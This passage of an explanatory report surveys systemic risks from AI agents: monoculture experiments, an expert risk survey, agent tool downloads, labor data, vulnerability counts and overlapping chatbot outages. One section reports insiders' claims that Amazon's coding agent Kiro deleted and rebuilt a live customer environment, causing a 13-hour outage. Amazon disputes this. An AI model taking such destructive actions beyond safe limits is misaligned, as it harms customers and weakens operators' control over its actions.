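Agents may also act alike because they stand to gain from it. Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, separated this motive from built-in similarity. They asked people and 16 language models for a simple answer, such as a letter of the alphabet or a city. In one version, any valid answer earned the reward. In another, two players had to give the same answer, and in a third, they had to give different ones. The players could not communicate.

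When any answer would do, for every model, copies matched each other more often than people did, which is the built-in similarity. Rewards changed the behavior of both groups. When matching was rewarded, copies of the same model agreed 72% of the time on average, compared with 31% for people. When differing was rewarded, the copies still agreed 27% of the time, compared with 3.5% for people. Pairs of different models showed the same pattern to a lesser degree.

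Giving different answers should be easier than giving the same one, because two players who know nothing about each other can pick letters at random and match only once in 26 tries on average. The models' written reasoning shows that they often understood the need for an obscure answer, but identical copies can easily settle on the same obscure answer. They did better when the researchers told them to list many valid answers and choose one at random. Telling a model that its partner was an identical copy made little difference on average.

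This kind of failure could occur even if every agent worked properly. Suppose a supplier closes and thousands of purchasing agents look for a replacement. If the agents run on the same model, many may choose the same replacement and exhaust its stock. The experiment suggests that telling agents to avoid the choice others would make would help only partly. However, the experiment used one-word answers and small stakes, and real purchasing agents would have different prices and locations to consider, which could lead them to choose differently.

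### How much agreement is too much

Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, dispute how researchers interpret such measurements. They argue that a claim of "too much" agreement needs a baseline for how much agreement to expect, and that the choice of baseline can determine the result. Garg also worked on the exam study, and Raghavan helped develop the theory of monoculture.

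Suppose two models have no connection, and each gets 90% of easy questions and 30% of hard ones right. On a test with equal numbers of each, both models score 60%. From these scores alone, we would expect both to be right or both to be wrong on 52% of questions. The actual figure is 70%, because both tend to succeed on the easy questions and fail on the hard ones. The correlation between their errors is about 0.38, close to the 0.40 that Begin and colleagues found between different models.

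Jo and colleagues therefore reanalyzed the HELM and Hugging Face data with item response theory, a method from educational testing. It estimates the chance of a correct response as Φ(aθ + d), where θ is the model's ability, d is how easy the item is, a is how much ability matters for that item, and Φ turns the total into a probability. Only agreement beyond what these estimates predict counts as excess. They treated each answer option as a separate item, so the method also accounts for tempting wrong answers. Once they included difficulty, the excess correlations shrank sharply, and some went from strongly positive to slightly negative.

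But this baseline can hide real monoculture. When Jo and colleagues analyzed only OpenAI's models, the excess correlation almost disappeared, because questions that all of them missed looked hard. When they added other companies' models, some of those questions turned out not to be hard for every model, and the correlation among OpenAI's models reappeared. They also proved that for any pattern of right and wrong answers, some sufficiently complex baseline can account for all the agreement, so data alone cannot settle which baseline is right.

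The models on Hugging Face fell into two groups, which matched the models' makers and families more closely than their accuracy or strongest subjects. Jo and colleagues conclude that some monoculture exists on Hugging Face. They leave the question open for HELM, which has a less varied set of models.

For a company with loan chatbots, the dispute matters mainly for choosing a remedy. Its staff will face the same backlog whether the chatbots fail because of shared training or because the applications are hard, but a backup model with different training would help only in the first case. The company can learn from raw correlations how often its current backup would fail along with the main system, but not whether a different backup would do better.

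### What experts expect

Adoption races and job losses happen over years and across whole industries, so they are difficult to reproduce in a laboratory. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, instead asked 272 experts to judge 24 risks in three rounds between September and November 2025. The study used the Delphi method, in which participants answer anonymously, see a summary of the others' answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. For each risk in their field, experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm over the next five years, from negligible to catastrophic.

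The experts rated competitive dynamics among the most severe risks, with an average of 3.49 out of 5. They gave it a 16.6% chance of causing catastrophic harm by 2030 if organizations and governments took no further measures against AI risks, and a 7% chance if they took "pragmatic" measures. Four of the study's categories are close to effects in the 2023 paper, though none corresponds exactly.

| Effect in the 2023 paper | Closest category | Chance of catastrophe with pragmatic measures | Difference in scope |
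|---|---|---|---|
| Adoption races | Competitive dynamics | 7% | Covers races between AI developers or states rather than firms that adopt agents |
| Labor displacement | Inequality and unemployment | 11% | Also covers worse jobs and exploitative dependence on employers |
| Shifting offense-defense balances | Weapons and cyberattacks | 12% | Includes biological and other weapons, and leaves out defense |
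| Correlated failures | Multi-agent risks | Between 5% and 10% | Also covers conflict and collusion between agents |

The experts apparently consider races easier to control than job losses. The comparison is weak because Saeri and colleagues described the measures only as pragmatic and cost-effective, so each expert may have imagined a different set. A risk that starts higher can also fall further.

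"Catastrophic" also covers a wide range of outcomes. It could mean more than a million deaths or a financial loss of $100 billion, which is the total if two million workers each lost $50,000 in pay. The study's scale also describes this level as "economic collapse". An expert who focused on the dollar figure would probably rate catastrophic job losses as much more likely than one who focused on the description.

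Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that specialists in a risk may be unusually worried about it, and that experts often give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than skilled forecasters do. Only 68 of the 272 participants claimed expertise in competitive dynamics, and only 66 in inequality and unemployment. Seeing each other's reasons may have corrected some misunderstandings, but it could not provide evidence that none of the participants had. The study also did not ask firms about their decisions, so it cannot show whether they adopt agents because they fear their rivals.

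The survey is more useful on who should act, which the 2023 paper mostly left unanswered. For most risks, the experts gave the main responsibility to developers of general-purpose AI and to governments, regulators and standards bodies. They considered users and the general public the most vulnerable. The team's summary, MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, adds that guardrails on models may not be enough when competition or the replacement of human labor causes the risk, and also suggests competition policy and labor protections. This supports the 2023 paper's call for wider policy.

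Responsibility for multi-agent risks is harder to assign. One expert wanted to hold infrastructure providers highly responsible, because agents reach other services through the providers' networks and the providers could require authentication for sensitive requests. Saeri and colleagues think more data would not settle such disagreements, which depend on how much blame a company deserves for harm caused by its customers' agents.

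## What records of jobs, cyberattacks and outages show

Experts can only estimate how severe the four effects may become, but companies' use of AI already shows up in download counts, payrolls, lists of security flaws and outage notices. Nobody kept these records to test the 2023 paper, and few of them separate agents from other kinds of AI.

### From reading to acting

An agent that can only read files may mislead its user, but it cannot delete anything. In *How are AI agents used?*, Stein (2026) examined how many of the tools that agents use can change things. Stein collected 177,436 tools that developers had published between November 2024 and February 2026, all using the Model Context Protocol, the most common open standard for connecting agents to other software. A language model sorted them into perception tools, which look things up; reasoning tools, which analyze; and action tools,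 which change something, for example by editing a file, sending an email or moving money. Fourteen people each checked 100 tools and agreed with this sorting 81% of the time.

Action tools rose from 27% to 65% of downloads over the 16 months. Much of the shift came from general-purpose tools, which let an agent operate a web browser or a whole computer. Total monthly downloads grew from about 80,000 in January 2025 to 14 million in February 2026, and the number of tool packages that can make payments rose from 47 to 1,578 over the same period. But about 90% of downloads were packages for software and IT work, so the data are much more informative about coding agents than about, say, bookkeeping agents.

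Downloads are also an imperfect measure of use. Stein counts one installation of a package as one use of every tool in it, so a package with one reading tool and nine action tools adds nine uses of action tools, even if the agent only ever reads. The data exclude companies' private tools, and Stein cautions that the figures may mostly reflect what developers are trying out.

The study shows that agents quickly gained the power to do damage, as they would in an adoption race. It cannot show whether firms vetted the agents first or hurried for fear of a rival. Stein cites a survey of companies and developers that deploy agents, in which 68% restricted them, typically to ten steps or fewer before a person intervenes. One would expect less caution in an all-out race.

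### Amazon's coding agent

In mid-December 2025, part of Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud division, went down for about 13 hours. People familiar with the matter told the Financial Times that engineers had let Amazon's coding agent, Kiro, change a system that customers used, and that Kiro then deleted and rebuilt the environment. Amazon blamed "user error", specifically misconfigured access controls, and denied that AI was the cause (Capacity, *AWS outage linked to its own AI tools*, 2026).

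Amazon said the outage affected only Cost Explorer, which helps customers track their cloud spending, in one of its two regions in mainland China. A far worse failure in October 2025 had disrupted Reddit, Snapchat and Lloyds Bank. Amazon traced that failure to database processes that had fallen out of sync.

Amazon and the anonymous insiders disagree about blame, but both accounts involve poor safeguards. An agent with narrower access could not have deleted the environment. Amazon said that Kiro asks for authorization by default before it acts, and that users configure which actions it may take. Amazon built, deployed and used the tool, so it had no outside party to blame, whereas the developer, deployer and user in the cheesecake example could blame one another.

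Competitive pressure is harder to establish. In the Uber crash that Zwetsloot and Dafoe described, investigators learned why engineers had switched off the emergency brake. The public evidence on Kiro, which consists of anonymous accounts and a company statement, does not include the engineers' reasons for giving it so much access. Companies in the wider industry do face some pressure. In early 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told a conference that companies unprepared to adopt AI workers quickly would be at "a huge disadvantage", and that adopting them would take "some risk". However, his company sells such workers, and his remark is not evidence of why Amazon's engineers acted as they did.

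Amazon's response is slight evidence against an adoption race. After the December incidents, it made peer review mandatory before anyone could get access to live systems. This slows engineers down, and Amazon did not wait for its rivals to do the same. The outage may, however, have changed Amazon's view of how much harm carelessness can do. On the available evidence, the Kiro case shows poor safeguards, and competitive pressure is a possible but unproven cause. The 2023 paper offered no separate remedy for adoption races. Amazon's rule resembles the paper's practice of requiring approval for risky actions, but it does not restrain other companies.

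### Young workers in exposed jobs

Payroll records allow a more direct test of labor displacement. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) studied millions of US workers through June 2026, using data from the payroll processor ADP. They found no evidence of widespread job losses. But among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in occupations exposed to AI was 19% lower than if it had kept pace with less exposed occupations. Experienced workers had no comparable gap. The gap for young workers has widened steadily since the researchers first reported it in August 2025.

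A 19% gap can open between more and less exposed occupations even if neither group loses young workers. Suppose each group starts with 100,000 young workers. If the less exposed group grows to 110,000, the gap leaves the exposed group at 89,100, fewer than at the start. If the less exposed group grows to 125,000, the same gap leaves the exposed group at 101,250, slightly more than at the start. In the second case there may have been no job losses, although many young people would have missed out on a job.

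Anything else that hit the exposed occupations harder also shows up in the comparison as an effect of AI. The researchers dealt with part of this problem in an earlier version, which tracked 3.5 to 5 million workers a month from January 2021 to September 2025, according to the news site Silicon Canals. They adjusted for shocks to individual firms and still found a 16% relative decline among young workers in the most exposed occupations, which include software development and customer service. A company-wide hiring freeze therefore cannot explain the result, but a slump in demand for new software developers that was unrelated to AI might explain it.

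Evidence from Denmark points the other way. Humlum and Vestergaard (2026), in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, linked surveys about AI chatbots to official records of earnings and hours. According to a 2025 version of the study, the surveys covered 25,000 workers and 7,000 workplaces in 11 occupations exposed to AI, in late 2023 and 2024. Most employers encouraged or supported chatbot use, and workers reported that the tools made them more productive. Yet Humlum and Vestergaard found no effect on earnings or hours for workers or workplaces, and ruled out any effect larger than 2% two years after the launch of ChatGPT.

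The share of young people in an occupation can explain at most part of the difference between the two studies. If they made up 8% of an occupation, a 19% drop in their number would reduce its total employment by only 1.5%, which is within the Danish study's margin. But *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* reports that the Danish result also holds for early-career jobs and for intensive users.

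Timing probably matters more. The Danish results stop two years after ChatGPT's launch, in late 2024, when the protocol behind Stein's agent tools had only just appeared. The American data run for another year and a half. The methods also differ. Humlum and Vestergaard used differences in chatbot adoption among Danish workers and workplaces, whereas Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared more exposed American occupations with less exposed ones. If all employers in an occupation hired fewer beginners, whether or not they had adopted chatbots themselves, the change would appear in the American comparison but might not appear in the Danish one. Differences between the two countries' labor markets may also explain some of the gap.

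Neither study isolates the effect of agents. The Danish study is about chatbots, and the American study measures exposure by occupation, not by what software employers use. The American gap widened as agents spread, but that is only suggestive evidence that agents contributed. The labor policies that OpenAI is paying outside groups to design have no results yet, so they don't show whether the active measures the 2023 paper called for would help.

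Adoption is uneven between countries. The United States has about 5% of the world's workers but accounted for about half of the agent-tool downloads that Stein could locate, all from 2025 or shortly before. Western Europe accounted for roughly another fifth. The true gap may be smaller, because Stein's location data come from a software registry with mostly Western users. The locations are also based on internet addresses, so a company in Brazil that runs its agents on a rented American server may be counted as American.

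### More flaws found than fixed

By mid-November 2026, researchers and companies had recorded more than 100,000 software vulnerabilities that year, over twice the total for 2025, as Clubic (2026) reported in *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025*. The security firm VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI. The share of flaws that attackers exploit stayed near 1.4%.

Even if this share stays stable, the number of exploited flaws can rise. At 1.4%, attackers would exploit 1,400 out of 100,000 flaws, at least twice as many as in 2025, when the total was below 50,000 and the same share would be fewer than 700. But many of these flaws may have existed for years before anyone recorded them, and some would have stayed open to attackers if they had gone unrecorded. A minor bug also counts the same as one that exposes a hospital's records, and the figures include only attacks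 that somebody noticed.

Finding flaws faster can favor either attackers or defenders, because a flaw stays exploitable until someone writes a fix and users install it. If both happen before an attacker finds the flaw, the attacker permanently loses that way in. Otherwise, the defender's discovery has changed little, and an attacker with a similar AI system may well find the same flaw. Releasing a fix also carries some risk, since attackers can compare the old and new versions of a program to locate the flaw, then target people who have not updated. The slowest step largely determines who benefits. In the attack-volume model, the limit was defenders' capacity to review attacks, but here it is the time of the people who maintain the software.

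Anthropic's public ledger of flaws that its AI systems found suggests how tight that limit is. A critical review by VulnCheck counted 217 flaws marked as fixed and 4,866 others that Anthropic had reported to maintainers, so about 4% of the total were marked as fixed (*Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, Infosecurity Magazine, 2026). Some of the others may have been too recent for maintainers to deal with, and maintainers may have fixed some without the ledger showing it. But if a program's volunteers can fix ten flaws a month and an AI system reports 50, the backlog grows to 480 in a year.

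Anthropic has also given defenders preferential access to its models. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced two versions of one underlying model. Fable is generally available with strong cybersecurity safeguards, while cybersecurity organizations can apply for Mythos. This is a trial of differential technological development, the remedy Shavit and colleagues suggested for this effect. It is one of the few remedies in Section 5 that a company has tried on a large scale.

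So far the trial has sped up the discovery of vulnerabilities much more than their repair. Nobody knows whether it has prevented attacks, because nobody can observe how many would have happened if everyone had received the model at the same time. Defenders keep their advantage only until attackers get a comparable system from someone else. To use that time well, developers and governments would probably have to fund maintainers, or AI systems that write and test fixes, as well as more discovery.

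### Three chatbots fail on one morning

On September 3, 2026, ChatGPT, Claude and Grok had overlapping outages. The table combines the companies' notices and statements with times from news reports, converted to Pacific time.

| Service | First trouble | Recovery | Company's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude (Anthropic) | 6:23 a.m. | 9:16 a.m. | An infrastructure issue |
| Grok (SpaceXAI) | 6:30 a.m. | 10:07 a.m. | An outage at its Memphis computing center |
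| ChatGPT (OpenAI) | 7:43 a.m. | 9:15 a.m. | A routing error |

Ticong (2026), in *ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, and Gemini Hit by Rare Overlapping Outages*, calculated that all three services had problems simultaneously for 93 minutes. Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026) reported that OpenAI fixed its routing error at around 8:17 a.m. but also logged a period of elevated errors. Counting only the routing error would reduce the overlap to 34 minutes.

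A link between the Claude and Grok outages is plausible. The two services failed within seven minutes of each other, and SpaceXAI apologized to its "impacted compute partners", without naming them, as well as to Grok's users. Anthropic is a large partner. *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) put the rent for Colossus 1, a SpaceX data center in Memphis, at $1.25 billion a month. But Anthropic did not say where its infrastructure issue occurred, and it also rents computing power from other companies.

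ChatGPT failed more than an hour later, and OpenAI did not mention Memphis in its explanation. ITPro reported in *Outages at OpenAI, Anthropic, and xAI should be a wake-up call* that some users suggested people locked out of Claude and Grok had rushed to ChatGPT and overloaded it. If so, one outage would have helped cause another without any shared equipment, and ChatGPT would have failed as a fallback because so many people needed it at once. OpenAI has not confirmed this. Amazon, Microsoft and Google reported no cloud outages that day, and the network company Cloudflare said its services were working normally. Ticong wrote the next day that none of the AI companies had linked the incidents, and Xinhua reported that a common cause remained unconfirmed.

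ChatGPT and Claude outages can also coincide by chance. Notebookcheck's *ChatGPT and Claude downtime* gives roughly 8 hours of downtime for ChatGPT and 13 for Claude over 90 days. If these were independent two-hour outages, a ChatGPT outage would overlap with a Claude outage about once in five years. The real chance is higher because busy hours strain several services together. Claude also has frequent smaller disruptions. IEEE ComSoc's *Ookla*, which summarizes data from the outage tracker Downdetector, reports 39 days of heavy disruption for Claude in the first quarter of 2026. A day counts when user reports exceed ten times the service's median, so Claude's rapid growth may have inflated the number. Even so, ChatGPT and Claude could easily have disruptions on the same day by chance.

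On July 23, a network maintenance failure at an outside infrastructure provider cut off traffic to one region, and users had trouble with ChatGPT and other OpenAI products for more than six hours, according to the company's incident report (OpenAI, 2026). As service began to recover, the provider's automatic protection against floods of malicious traffic caused a second wave of disruption. A failure at one provider can therefore disrupt several products, and a safeguard can prolong the disruption.

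Neither event is evidence of algorithmic monoculture. A power failure at a data center can stop very different models at once, even if they were trained independently. Outage records also leave out the shared mistakes that the laboratory tests measured, because a model that gives a wrong answer is still running. A company can guard against a data center failure by choosing a supplier that uses a different data center, but this doesn't protect it from shared mistakes. Stein considered structural risks from agents mostly theoretical as of early 2026.

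### Fallbacks and monitoring

Users had some fallbacks on September 3. The AI Downside, a blog critical of AI, reported in *ChatGPT, Claude and Grok Went Down at the Same Time* (2026) that Anthropic's Sonnet model kept working while its more capable Opus model returned errors, and that many sessions already open kept running. This fits Anthropic's first notice, which listed problems with Opus and two other models but not Sonnet. Google's Gemini may have been another option. Some users complained about it, but CircleID's *ChatGPT, Claude and Grok Suffer Overlapping Service Outages* found no matching incident in Google's cloud service records.

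A company's software often cannot switch to a different chatbot in seconds, as a person can. According to Ticong, engineers need to write switching instructions in advance for a program that depends on one supplier, and coding tools may stay unavailable until engineers reroute them. Ticong recommends temporarily removing the main model before any real outage to see whether employees can finish the same task without it. Such a drill would show the company with the loan chatbots how a total failure would affect it. The drill would be more realistic if the company also removed every other model in the same data center.

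To do that, a company needs to know where its suppliers run their models. Charlie Dai, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, told ITPro that customers cannot judge their risk when several suppliers fail and nobody clearly establishes why. It is also unknown how many companies relied on human staff that morning, or how well the staff coped. A three-hour outage is a mild test because most office work can be delayed that long.

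Regulators have begun to try the monitoring that the 2023 paper recommended. In a collaboration that included Stein's tool count, the UK AI Security Institute and the Bank of England tried tracking the tools that let agents make payments. According to Stein, some regulators also monitor how much critical institutions depend on a few language models. The tool count can give early warning that thousands of agents are gaining the ability to move money, but it can't show how many of them run in the same building.
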